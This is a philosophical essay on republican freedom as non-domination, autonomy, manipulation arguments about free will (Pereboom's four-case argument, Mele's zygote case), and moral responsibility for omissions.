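Pettit also thinks that Berlin's view has an absurd consequence of its own, which he calls "liberation by ingratiation" and which Moen (2023) discusses in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*. If freedom is only the absence of interference, a slave could free himself by flattering his owner until the owner no longer wanted to interfere. A republican will say that the slave is as unfree as before and now has to grovel as well.

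### What domination is

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that a person is free to do or not do something to the extent that nobody else has "the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in the choice. Domination is the opposite: someone else has the power to interfere in a person's choice, and that person does not control the power.

The "someone else" may be an individual or an organised group, but it must be an agent, so a flood can ruin a farmer without dominating him. Poverty and sexist customs matter to republicans largely because they leave some people at the mercy of others.

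Besides force, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and deceiving someone about it. An employer who would sack a worker for speaking out has replaced her option of speaking out with speaking out and losing her job. Offering her a reward she can turn down is not interference, because it adds an option and leaves her original ones in place.

Domination depends on the power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it, and that power comes in degrees. A person who would lose or risk little by interfering dominates more than one who would have to take a serious risk. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that the holder must know about the power. An employer who could have a worker deported, but has never discovered this, does not yet dominate her in that respect. The worker need not know about the power to be dominated, so she may learn years later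 that she was less free than she thought.

The word "uncontrolled" distinguishes domination from ordinary help and government. In an example of Pettit's that Moen retells, a man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. That evening the man asks for the key back, and the friend refuses. The friend is interfering, but only as the man told him to, and he does not dominate the man as long as the man can make sure he goes no further. If instead the friend would have ignored any instructions and just happened to want the cupboard shut, the man would have been under his friend's power, even though he would have spent the same sober evening.

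The kindly master is like a friend who ignores instructions, in that the slave gets to do what he wants only because the master happens to want that too. Ending the domination would require something that protects the slave even if the master's wishes change. Republicans disagree about who or what must control the master's power. Some say the person subject to it must do so, directly or indirectly. Others accept control by people who take his side, or by well-designed laws. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in her blood, whether or not she is aware of them.

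No law can make interference impossible, so republicans need some standard for when protection is good enough. Pettit proposes the "eyeball test", by which people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of their power to interfere. He applies it to the "basic liberties", such as speech, association, movement and choice of work, which everybody can exercise at the same time. Being subject to someone's power over something outside these liberties may be no great loss.

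### Counting combinations

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree that slaves are generally less free but deny that this calls for a new definition of freedom. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, explains that they dispute the republican account of what freedom means, not republican policies.

On the "pure negative" conception, a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, illustrates this with a neighbour's garden. A three-metre wall that he cannot climb makes him unfree to enter. He remains free to enter if the wall is two metres high and he could scramble over it, or if there is an open door but a credible threat to kill him if he walks through it. This conception seems poorly suited to explaining how a master who does nothing makes anyone unfree.

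Carter answers that we should ask how much freedom a person has overall, and that this depends on which actions she can combine. Someone who can do any one of three things, but no more than one, has three courses of action, while someone who can do them in any combination has seven and is clearly freer. A bandit who demands "your money or your life" leaves his victim able to keep the money or walk away, but not both.

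Carter also thinks it would be absurd to call two people equally free if others are 99 per cent likely to prevent one from doing something and 1 per cent likely to prevent the other. Each combination of actions therefore counts for less the more likely others are to prevent it.

A master can reduce a slave's freedom in this way without doing anything. The slave may get away with speaking frankly if he is humble about it, or with not bowing if he keeps quiet, but he probably cannot speak frankly and refuse to bow at the same time.

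The following figures are invented for illustration and are much simpler than a real measure would be. At the end of a meal, a man can say what he thinks of his host's politics or keep quiet, and he can bow as he leaves or walk straight out. The table shows the probability that nobody would stop him from completing each of these four courses of action.

| Course of action | Free labourer | Slave of a touchy master | Slave of a master certain never to interfere |
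|---|---|---|---|
| Speak and bow | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Speak and walk out | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Keep quiet and bow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep quiet and walk out | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4.00 | 3.20 | 4.00 |

The slave of the touchy master can still speak and can still walk out, but nearly all the freedom he has lost is the freedom to do both. He has lost it even if he bows every day and his master never has to do anything.

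Kramer uses the same idea to answer the charge about flattery. In an example that Moen describes, Barry the bully stops Ernest from eating an apple until Ernest flatters him. Ernest was free all along to flatter Barry and then eat the apple, and he never becomes free to eat it without flattering him, so the flattery gives him no new freedom. As long as Barry demands flattery, Ernest is less free than someone who can eat his apple without it.

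This is a good reply for most real masters, husbands and employers. Their kindness tends to have limits, which the people who live with them learn. The touchy master is in a state of conditional readiness, like the mother in the garden who would seize her son's wrist if he changed his mind. Carter says that someone is *actually* unfree to do a thing if another person would step in and make it impossible were she to try. On his account, the vengeful mother makes her son less free, while the mother who would do nothing either way does not.

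### A master who would never interfere

The last column of the table is difficult for Carter and Kramer. If the master is certain never to interfere, whatever the slave does, the slave scores the same as the free labourer. The pure negative conception therefore implies that such a master does not reduce the slave's freedom.

Kramer uses an example, recounted in Boccacci's *Domination and Freedom* (2023), to make it easier to accept that unused power need not make others unfree. A giant of enormous strength and intelligence is born in a village, where she could make everyone do her will. She loathes the idea and goes to live in distant hills to avoid meeting anyone. It would be odd to say that she makes the villagers unfree. Boccacci also quotes an example from Boudewijn de Bruin, in which Tania stands in front of the lift that Sue needs to get home. The country is in anarchy, and Tania is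 strong enough to keep Sue out, but she moves aside whenever Sue approaches the button. De Bruin points out that Sue can do exactly what she could do if Tania were not there.

The giant example seems to support Kramer's view, but the lift example fits it less easily. Tania never stops Sue, yet Sue gets home every evening because Tania lets her.

Pettit might be able to agree about the giant, since he allows that a person's ability to interfere varies with how "psychologically congenial" she finds it. If the giant could not bring herself to hurt anyone, perhaps she lacks the power to do so. But then an equally kind master would lack it too, and Lovett and Pettit insist that benevolence is no protection. To hold both views, they would have to distinguish a master who is unwilling to interfere from one who cannot bring himself to, and a slave could hardly tell which kind of master he had.

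In *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Goldwater (2020) argues that slavery always interferes with a slave, however mild his owner. On his view, prison walls likewise interfere with a prisoner even while he sits still in his cell, and a law interferes with people who never break it. This is convincing about real slaves. In the United States, northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped to keep slaves in bondage, whatever their owners were like. But a prison wall would stop a prisoner who tried to leave. A master who would let his slave do anything, including leave for good, is more like Tania than like a wall.

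Boccacci prefers the liberal conception of freedom but thinks that counting combinations does not fully answer the republicans. An unskilled slave with a generous master might become destitute if freed, and other people would then constantly obstruct him. By Carter's count, he could have more freedom as a slave. Boccacci accepts the count and argues that domination also lowers the *value* of a person's freedom. Freedom can be valuable apart from any particular use of it. A non-smoker may be glad that it is up to her whether to smoke, and people who are unsure what they will want later have reason to keep their options open.

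A master might spoil this kind of value. A slave with a year's permission to work an orchard would be unwise to plant trees that take ten years to fruit. But if he somehow knew that his master would never interfere, he could plant them as safely as anyone. Anything his freedom still lacked would have to come from its depending on his master's permission, which is what republicans objected to in the first place.

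### Everyone else's power

If an unused power is enough to make someone unfree, it may be hard to find anyone who is free. Ten neighbours could shut a man in his house if they joined forces. Simpson (2017) makes a similar objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. Republicans say that the state will dominate its citizens unless the people can resist it. But a people strong enough to resist the state is also strong enough to dominate any individual, whatever the law says. The people may choose to leave him alone, but republicans do not accept self-restraint as protection, even when a kindly master shows it.

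Pettit replies that a power somebody has differs from a power somebody might come to have. Ten neighbours who have never thought of acting together are not yet an agent that could interfere with anyone. They might become one, and the man should worry about this to the extent that it is likely, but for now nobody dominates him. This is true even if each neighbour would gladly join in, as long as they do not know this about each other. By contrast, the racists in a café already dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him in telling the customer to get out.

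This has the odd result that a conversation between the neighbours could take away the man's freedom while he is asleep. Pettit would probably accept that. He grants that people are likely to discover such powers, but says this makes domination likely and does not mean it has already begun.

Moen sets out a more modest answer from Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett. They require only that everyone knows the law generally punishes uncontrolled interference, so that people can deal with one another as if nobody would think interfering worth the punishment. People may then ignore many of the powers others have over them.

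Ignoring a power because no one is likely to use it differs from Carter's appeal to probability, though the two sound alike. Carter's measure depends on the overall chance of interference, while Lovett and Pettit ask how well protected a person would be if the other did turn hostile, however unlikely that is. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a slave's master has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile this year, and that nothing would stop him. A free man's neighbour has a 20 per cent chance of turning hostile, but the police would stop him 95 times in 100. The slave and the free man each face a 1 per cent chance of interference, so on Carter's measure their losses of freedom are the same, other things being equal. By Lovett and Pettit's standard, the free man is much better off because the police would usually stop a hostile neighbour.

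But the police have wills of their own. Moen points out that legal protection depends on officials and on norms that make citizens watch them, and those norms can change. The free man still relies on other people's goodwill, but he does not have to rely on the goodwill of the person he has reason to fear.

### Inferiority

Niko Kolodny argued in 2023 that republicans are right to object to masters but give the wrong reason. On his view, people have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and the slave's complaint is about inferiority rather than unfreedom. Pettit, in reply, calls this inferiority "subordination".

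One person can be subordinate to another because he has power over her, or because she has less power or status. But the difference must show in how they treat each other: either the stronger person uses his power or welcomes having it, or the weaker person submits, perhaps by feeling grateful that he leaves her alone. The difference also matters less if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. This view explains the cases of the giant and the lift rather well. The villagers never meet the giant, so they have no occasion to defer to her, while Sue meets Tania every evening.

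Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about what might have happened instead of what actually happens. Pettit answers that having power over someone is a fact about the actual world, even if nobody uses that power. He adds that words like "master" and "servitude" have always referred to power, and that people in servitude would complain of the power first and of their low rank second.

Pettit's main objection concerns the remedy each view implies. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit claims that if the trouble were only subordination, it would be enough for Torvald to be full of goodwill and perhaps regret his power. On that view, Nora could also end the subordination herself by refusing to submit, and would be partly to blame if she didn't. A republican would instead tell them to change the law that gives Torvald this power.

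Pettit is too quick about Torvald, because the conditions he quotes from Kolodny make the weaker person's gratitude enough for subordination. If Nora felt grateful for Torvald's goodwill, she would still be subordinated. But if she felt neither fear nor gratitude, and Torvald took no satisfaction in his position, Kolodny's objection would no longer apply, even though the law still gave Torvald power over her. Anyone who thinks she would still have a grievance has a reason to side with Pettit. Pettit and Kolodny could agree about nearly every actual marriage, since this kind of power usually affects the feelings of at least one spouse.

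### Contentment and autonomy

A slave might like his master and his work, and approve of the life he leads. Philosophers disagree about whether such a life could be autonomous, or self-determined.

Marina Oshana holds that a slave cannot be autonomous, because autonomy is real authority over how one lives, and the slave's master has that authority even if he never exercises it. She thinks this is true even if the slave is content, or thought clearly about slavery beforehand and chose it. John Christman, by contrast, makes autonomy depend on how people came to have their values and whether they can endorse them on reflection. On his account, a man living a life of obedience may be autonomous if he could look back honestly on how he came to value that life without feeling that it was forced on him or alien to him.

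Christman's condition about the past is meant to keep a prisoner from counting as autonomous if he has learned to love his cell only because he cannot leave it. A nun who takes a vow of obedience after years of thought can still meet the condition. On Oshana's view, the nun gives up some of her autonomy if her superior really has the final say over her life. Christman objects that this view builds a particular ideal of independence into the idea of autonomy, and so discounts people who have thoughtfully chosen to live otherwise. But Oshana can reply that a person does not keep authority over her life just because she chose to hand it over.

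Both views seem partly right. The nun acts on her own values, but someone else can overrule her. If self-determination requires only acting on one's own values, an unused power to overrule her leaves it intact. If it also requires that nobody else can overrule her, then even a slave with the most indulgent master is not fully self-determining.

### Unfree but responsible

Suppose the kindly master's slave runs the household and beats a kitchen boy with a stick for dropping a dish. The master could have stopped him, as he could have stopped anything the slave did. But the slave could not excuse himself by saying that he lived under another man's power. He knew that the beating was wrong, he was not acting out of fear, and he could have put the stick down. He is therefore fully responsible for what he did, even though he is unfree by republican standards.

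There is no contradiction here, because the word "free" has a different test in each debate. Republicans ask what powers other people have over someone. Philosophers debating free will ask how the person came to act, and some also ask whether he could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes the two discussions as distinct, though sometimes related. Goldwater notes that a person can have the free will to break a law without being politically free to break it. On Pettit's definition, Frankfurt's Black dominates Jones by standing ready to control his decision, yet Frankfurt still holds Jones responsible.

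Another person's power can excuse someone when it affects why she acts. Carter distinguishes being free to do something from doing it freely. A man who hands his wallet to a bandit could have refused, but he does not hand it over freely, because he does so out of fear of a terrible penalty. If the slave had beaten the boy because he thought his master would otherwise whip him, we would judge him more gently. A lifetime of deferring might also leave a person poor at judging for himself, which could reduce his responsibility even when he is not afraid.

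### Children

Children are an awkward case for republicans, since they cannot avoid living under somebody's power. A three-year-old whom nobody could stop would soon come to harm. Pettit says that a free society enables its members, or "at least its adult, able-minded" and relatively permanent residents, to have the status of free persons. This qualification avoids the absurd demand that toddlers be independent of their parents, but it does not settle what republicans should think of parents' power.

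A young child cannot control his parents' power over him as the man with the alcohol cupboard controls his friend's. He cannot tell them when to overrule him, or hold them to it. But some republicans accept that other people can exercise control on a person's behalf, as relatives, teachers and courts can for a child. On this view, a mother can send her son to his room without dominating him if others would step in when she used her power against his interests. Anca Gheaus, a philosopher who has written on child-rearing from a republican point of view, doubts that such checks can ever be complete. She thinks that raising children in families always involves some domination, and that we should keep it to a minimum.

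Kolodny's ideas also help explain why a mother's power over her son seems less objectionable than a master's over a slave. Most children outgrow it, and parents usually give up control as they do. A mother who could still decide where her thirty-year-old son lived and whom he saw would dominate him, however kind she was.

Of her powers over the boy, the power to stop him from throwing the stone is the easiest to defend. No adult has a basic liberty to break other people's windows, and a republican state would stop him itself if it could act in time. If republicans have a complaint on his behalf, it is about her power over his choice of friends, reading and religion, and about how little anyone else could do if she used it badly.

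## When control is exercised: manipulated and designed agents

The mother in the garden does nothing to make her son throw the stone, whether she is idle or ready to grab his wrist. If she has instead hypnotised him, he may still think before he throws, but he wants to break the window only because she wants it broken.

The philosopher Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control". In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna quotes Kane's example of *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The people in Skinner's community can do whatever they want, because its planners have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. Kane thinks their wills are not their own, because someone else created their purposes.

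Most people would excuse the hypnotised boy, but it is hard to say why. If determinism is true, every choice has causes that go back to before the chooser was born, and a hypnotist may seem to be just one more cause. Some philosophers use this difficulty to argue that determinism would excuse everyone.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

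1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts thinking about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would have spared her if they had left him alone.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time. They cannot control him directly after that, but their program ensures that he will decide to kill White.
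3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in the same selfish way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world and came to reason in that way without anyone planning it.

In every case, Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, and not from an irresistible desire. He wants to have the desire that he acts on. He would have spared White if he had had certain other reasons, and he can often restrain himself on moral grounds. The argument then goes like this:

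1. Plum is not responsible for the killing when the neuroscientists press the button.
2. No difference between any of the cases and the next one affects his responsibility.
3. Therefore Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic case either.
4. The best explanation is that factors beyond his control determined his decision.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for a decision that such factors determine.

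"Responsible" here means that Plum deserves blame simply because he knowingly did wrong, and not because blaming him would do any good.

In the original version of the button case, the scientists directly produced Plum's every state from moment to moment. Critics objected that this Plum was hardly an agent, and Pereboom switched to a single press of the button. Matheson defends the argument against that criticism in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015) and regards the new version as significantly weaker.

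In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom uses invented figures to show that the button does not make Plum's selfishness irresistible. The scientists calculate that it will take exactly 15 units of added selfishness to make him decide to kill White, and they add 15. If he had just heard that a journal had accepted his paper, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared her.

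The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suspected that people excuse Plum because they assume the scientists would have added more units if needed. Pereboom therefore stipulates that their equipment cannot produce more than 15. Plum's situation is now the reverse of that of Frankfurt's Jones. Jones acts without interference, but Black would have stopped him from choosing differently. The scientists do interfere with Plum, but if good news had put him in a better mood, nobody could have stopped him from sparing White. If we still excuse Plum, we do so because of what the scientists did to him, not what they would have done.

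### A goddess and a zygote

Alfred Mele's best-known case involves no interference with an adult's brain. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature of her deterministic universe and everything about its present state. From these she works out that if she assembles a particular zygote in a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring about the event. Ernie grows up to be healthy, thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later he considers what to do, judges one act to be best, and does it. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the case and the argument that Mele bases on it, which comes to this:

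1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way any normal zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

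Mele does not accept this conclusion himself, because he is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible.

### Looking for a difference

Compatibilists can excuse the Plum whose brain the scientists alter, and still blame ordinary people in a deterministic world, if they can find a relevant difference between the two. McKenna calls this the soft-line reply. Many who give it look for the difference in how people acquire the values they act on.

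De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe two of Mele's characters. Chuck enjoys killing people. He used to have qualms about cruelty, but he deliberately trained himself out of them, and he murders a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, is surprised to find that this fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. Although Sally and Chuck reason alike, many people would blame only Chuck. On what De Marco and Cyr call a bypassing view, Sally has an excuse because the psychologists bypassed her ability to examine her values and decide whether to keep them.

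A bypassing view also excuses Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm changes her in the same way. The view can also excuse agents whose actions are not determined. Paru has the same operation as Sally, but it is undetermined until the last moment whether she will kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other, or faint. She kills one of them, and seems no more to blame than Sally.

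Bypassing views give no grounds for excusing Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities that she could bypass. Anyone who thinks he has an excuse needs a different reason.

Even the button case is disputed. John Martin Fischer excuses Plum there because the reasoning that leads to the killing is not Plum's own. Pereboom replies that passing influences affect people's reasoning all the time. A man may behave badly after hearing that his team has lost, or generously after hearing that a journal has accepted his paper, and we don't usually say that his reasoning has stopped being his own. Pereboom thinks the same is true of the button. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff goes further and argues that when manipulators intervene directly, the result is not an exercise of intentional agency at all.

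Other soft-liners say the victim is excused because he is subject to another person's will. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss an example from Gideon Yaffe. Someone shuts a child in a dark room for years to make him docile, while another child grows up equally docile in similar conditions through bad luck. If the unlucky child started to become more independent, nothing would reverse the change, whereas the jailer would notice and correct any such change in his prisoner. Yaffe concludes that the jailer leaves his victim with fewer possible lives than bad luck would. This explains what is sinister about manipulators, but it doesn't excuse Natalie, since no one was trying to make her a killer.

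McKenna thinks soft-line replies only postpone the problem. Whatever condition a compatibilist adds, an opponent can describe a manipulator who makes sure the victim meets it. To prevent this, the compatibilist would have to show that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of an ordinary free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to do so.

Russell (2010), in *Selective Hard Compatibilism*, asks why an agent's history should matter to responsibility. He imagines two people who have the same abilities and think, decide and act in the same way. One got her way of deciding from nature and the other from a manipulator, and neither chose it. Russell thinks it is arbitrary to hold only one of them responsible unless someone can explain why the difference in origin matters.

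The bypassing view can explain the difference between Sally and Ernie, at least for adults. The psychologists' operation removed Sally's own character, which would have prevented the killing, whereas Ernie never had any other character to lose.

### Holding Plum responsible

McKenna gives a hard-line reply, which accepts that the four Plums are alike and questions whether any of them has an excuse. He starts with the Plum who grew up normally, who can feel remorse and pride, resents being wronged, and understands what other people expect of him. Someone who is undecided about determinism should not be certain that this Plum is blameless, since that is the question at issue. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, she should not be certain that the Plum in the button case is blameless either.

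Pereboom answers that an undecided person should be open to anything that might clarify the matter, and that the button case does so. McKenna concedes that the case counts somewhat against compatibilism, but he offers a case on the other side. Ann, as a child, watched a parent die slowly through an early and brutal form of chemotherapy, and she came to believe that life is short and should not be wasted. She did not choose this influence, but she sees it as a source of her freedom rather than an obstacle to it, and most people would hold her responsible for how she lives. McKenna also trusts our judgements about people like Ann more than those about remote-controlled brains, because we learned to talk about responsibility in ordinary life.

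Ann's case is less like the button case than McKenna needs it to be, because she had years to test what she had learned, whereas Plum has only as long as it takes him to decide. McKenna's conclusion is also modest, since he claims only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility. That may be enough to resist Pereboom's argument, but it leaves open whether the neighbour should be angry with a manipulated boy.

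Some philosophers suspect that we excuse manipulated people because we blame their manipulators instead. Natalie's case counts against this, since no one manipulated her. Mele also suggests imagining that Diana is insane and so not responsible. If Ernie still seems blameless, the reason cannot be that we blame Diana.

Fischer is a hard-liner about Ernie. He imagines that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceive him when their contraception fails. Whether they wanted a child surely makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility thirty years later. Fischer thinks it would still make no difference if they had intended him to do exactly what he does, or if Diana took their place. He admits that someone who starts with Diana may reach the opposite conclusion, and calls the result a stalemate.

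John and Mary may happen to be right about what their son will do, but Diana picks the zygote because she knows what it will lead to, and she would presumably have made another if this one had led to something else. This may not excuse Ernie, but it makes his act part of Diana's plan, whereas it was never part of his parents' plan.

Patrick Todd starts from a weaker premise that is harder for hard-liners to resist, just that manipulation makes Ernie *less* blameworthy. If there is no relevant difference between Ernie and anyone else in a deterministic world, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy, and Todd thinks this is enough to refute compatibilism. But some compatibilists accept that determinism makes people less blameworthy and deny that this refutes their view.

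### Who may blame him

If determinism is true and Pereboom is right, the idle mother's son is no more responsible than a boy whose mother has manipulated him. If the hard-liners are right, the manipulated boy may be just as responsible as the idle mother's son, provided he can still reason normally. So on either view, the son's responsibility does not depend on his mother leaving her power unused. Russell agrees with the hard-liners about the manipulated boy but thinks the manipulation changes what his mother is entitled to say to him.

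Suppose a woman has secretly arranged which reasons will move a boy. When she tells him off for breaking a window, she is complaining that he failed to do something she had decided he would not do. Russell calls this fraud or self-deception, and says she can blame only herself. A neighbour who has arranged nothing may hold the boy responsible, just as she would any other boy with the same powers of reasoning. Russell calls this position selective hard compatibilism.

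Russell applies it to God as well. If God ordained everything people do, he could not fairly hold them to account for it, but they could still hold one another to account. Similarly, the people of Walden Two may blame each other, but the planners who condition them may not blame them. Russell also considers an artificial man like Frankenstein's creature, but with a normal mind. He thinks it would be unfair and discriminatory for anyone except the man's controller to treat him as not responsible.

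Todd argues that if God could not fairly blame Ernie for a murder that God had planned, the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. Matt King replies that if Ernie isn't blameworthy, nobody could fairly blame him, so Todd's explanation doesn't show why it seems especially wrong for God to blame him. Russell's view explains this.

Russell's account is less convincing about how everyone else may treat the controlled agent. A citizen of Walden Two has lived with his values all his life, but a boy who had no wish to break anything until his mother altered his mind that morning can protest that the wish was hers. Russell would answer that the boy has the same abilities as any other vandal. The neighbour might still think he deserves a milder scolding than a boy who had decided to break something without anyone altering his mind.

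Russell's reasoning does not apply to the idle mother. She did not decide whether her son would listen to reason, so she is not pretending when she tells him that he should have. She may still have lost the right to criticise him, because it seems hypocritical to scold a child for something she was content to watch.

### Between unused and exercised control

Some cases are hard to classify as either unused or exercised control. A designer may set a person's character and never intervene again, or a controller may alter only a few of his choices. A person may also change his behaviour because he knows that someone could control him, even if that someone never would. The table shows what each view seems to imply about whether such a person is responsible, assuming that determinism is true and that he can still reason normally.

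| View | Designer who never intervenes again | Controller who alters a few choices | Known power that nobody uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism excuses everyone | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Bypassing excuses | Responsible | Responsible for unaltered choices; less so, or not at all, for seriously altered ones | Responsible |
| Being subject to a manipulator's will excuses | Not fully responsible | Not fully responsible for altered choices; unclear for the rest | Responsible, unless she is using his fear to steer him |
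| Hard line | May be responsible | May be responsible for all of them | Responsible |
| Selective hard compatibilism | Responsible, but the designer may not blame him | Responsible, but the controller may not blame him for altered choices | Responsible, and the holder of the power may blame him |

Diana designs a zygote so that the person it becomes, Ernie, will do what she wants. He would do it even if she died as soon as she had made the zygote, so she exercises control over him even though she does nothing during his lifetime. Yaffe's jailer has to keep watching his prisoner, but De Marco and Cyr suggest that Diana could have done all the necessary checking when she made her plan. In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr mentions a compromise on which altering an adult's character greatly reduces his responsibility but designing a person from the start does not.

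How much a designer controls depends on what she knows and how much she settles. If she only wanted a bold child, and he grew up to throw stones at windows, she shaped his character but did not choose the act. Her control also depends on whether his choices are determined. Russell points out that if a designer could implant a power of choice that left the decision open until the person made it, she could not use that power to control him.

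Suppose the mother has a device that can alter her son's choices, and she uses it about once a month. Frankfurt would judge each choice by what actually moved the boy, so when she doesn't use the device, she is merely standing ready and what he does is his own. On Yaffe's view, her monitoring may limit him even if she never has to correct him. But De Marco and Cyr point out that Black limits Jones in much the same way. Many philosophers think Jones is responsible, so they would need a reason to excuse the boy for the choices his mother left alone.

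Altering an agent's desires does not always excuse what the agent does, either. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has resolved to give up snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes hidden messages that give him an urge to eat one. He can always resist, and gives in about one time in twenty. Mele thinks it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on whether the urge came from the manipulator or arose in the normal way.

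Small alterations can add up, however. If the mother spent ten years removing her son's generous impulses, even the choices she left alone would come from a character she had largely made. Judging each choice separately would then be misleading, and she would be more like Diana than Black.

Finally, suppose the boy sees his mother watching and puts the stone down because he expects her to stop him, though she would in fact have let him throw it. Her presence changes what he does only because he takes it into account, as he might a policeman or a barking dog. She has not bypassed his reasoning, and she is not manipulating him unless she is deliberately using his fear to control him. He is responsible for putting the stone down, though he deserves less credit than if he had done it for the neighbour's sake.

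Her unused power was relevant because he knew she was there. Yet his belief about her power, rather than the power itself, affected him. He would have put the stone down even if she had sprained her ankle and could not have reached him in time.

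## When the one who did not intervene is responsible

Few people would blame the mother for the window if she had sprained her ankle and could not have reached her son. But being able to stop him is not enough to make her blameworthy. The man next door and a woman walking past may have been just as able to stop the throw, yet hardly anyone would blame all three equally. Anyone who blames the mother must think something else was true of her. Perhaps she knew what was happening, had a real opportunity to prevent it, could have prevented it with little effort or risk, or had a duty to act.

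### What she knew

Fischer discusses an example of Randolph Clarke's in which Sam promises to babysit Freddy but forgets. Sam could easily have gone, and lacked only the awareness that he should. Clarke still holds him responsible for not turning up, because he is responsible for forgetting. We would probably excuse Sam if a blow to the head had erased the memory.

So the mother may be to blame even if she did not know what her son was doing, as long as she should have known. Suppose the neighbour telephoned that morning to warn her that the boy was collecting stones, and she ignored the warning. She does not know that he is throwing them, but she had good reason to check. She still seems less to blame than a mother who watches him do it. Similarly, Blomberg thinks that people who negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing can be responsible for it without being fully blameworthy.

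### Sharks in the water

John believes he could save a drowning child but cannot be bothered to swim out. In fact, sharks would have eaten him on the way, so Fischer holds him responsible for not trying but not for failing to save the child. Fischer judges some other cases in the same way. Sue hates the local farmers and refuses to do a rain dance that she sincerely believes would end their drought. She is not responsible for the drought. A small-time thug decides against robbing an old man whose car has a flat tyre, unaware that gangsters are guarding the car and would have shot him first. The thug may deserve some credit for his decision, but none for the fact that the old man still has his money.

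These cases suggest that a person is responsible for not doing something only if she could have done it. Frankfurt disagreed and changed the story about John. Suppose there are no sharks, and John never considers a rescue. If he had begun to consider one, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. John still could not have saved the child, but now he seems responsible for failing to.

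Fischer explains the difference by extending guidance control to omissions. On his account, John has guidance control over his failure to save the child if he meets two conditions:

1. His not swimming out comes from his own way of deciding, which responds to reasons. It may seem odd to ask what produced something that did not happen, so Fischer looks at what led John to do what he did instead, which was to walk on along the beach.
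2. The outcome depends on how John moves. If he had swum out, the child would have lived.

With sharks in the water, John meets only the condition about how he decides. In Frankfurt's version he meets both conditions. The irresistible desire never arose, so it had no part in his decision, and he would have reached the child if he had swum out. Fischer concludes that responsibility for an omission, like responsibility for an act, requires guidance control but not the ability to do otherwise.

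The condition about the outcome is harder to apply than it looks. When Fischer asks what would have happened if someone had acted differently, he ignores events that did not occur but would have led to the same result. Otherwise, a gunman could excuse himself by pointing out that another gunman would have fired if he hadn't. But the philosopher Philip Swenson describes a beach where the sharks are in a pen, and an evil observer would have released them if John had jumped in. Fischer's rule seems to exclude the release of the sharks, which would make John responsible for failing to save the child. It is hard to believe that his responsibility depends on whether the sharks were already loose.

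*Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Cova 2017) sets out and rejects a more radical conclusion drawn by Swenson. Swenson argues that if John is not responsible when the sharks are in a pen, he is also not responsible when there are no sharks and the observer instead monitors his thoughts, ready to stop him from deciding to attempt a rescue. By the same reasoning, a man who saves a child is not responsible for saving it if someone was ready to make him do so. If Swenson is right, Frankfurt's examples fail for acts as well as omissions.

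Cova replies that a person fails to do something, in the relevant sense, only if he had an opportunity to do it. Marcel, who died a few years ago, did not water the neighbour's plants this week, but it would be strange to say that he failed to. With sharks in the water, John had no opportunity to save the child, so he did not fail to save it and cannot be responsible for such a failure. When the observer only watches John's thoughts, Cova is inclined to say that John did have an opportunity, since he would have had a chance of saving the child if he had formed the intention to. By contrast, a person can save a child even if he could not have refrained from doing so.

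On this view, acts and omissions differ because a person can omit something only if she has an opportunity to do it, but can do something without an opportunity to refrain. Swenson calls such a difference arbitrary, but Cova thinks it follows from what an omission is. Clarke and Alison McIntyre also ask whether the person would have done the thing if she had decided to and tried. McIntyre imagines a forest ranger who decides not to light a backfire, a controlled burn that would stop a forest fire from spreading. If his matches were wet, he is not responsible for failing to stop the fire. If they were dry, and the only obstacle was a neurologist who would have intervened to change his mind, he is responsible.

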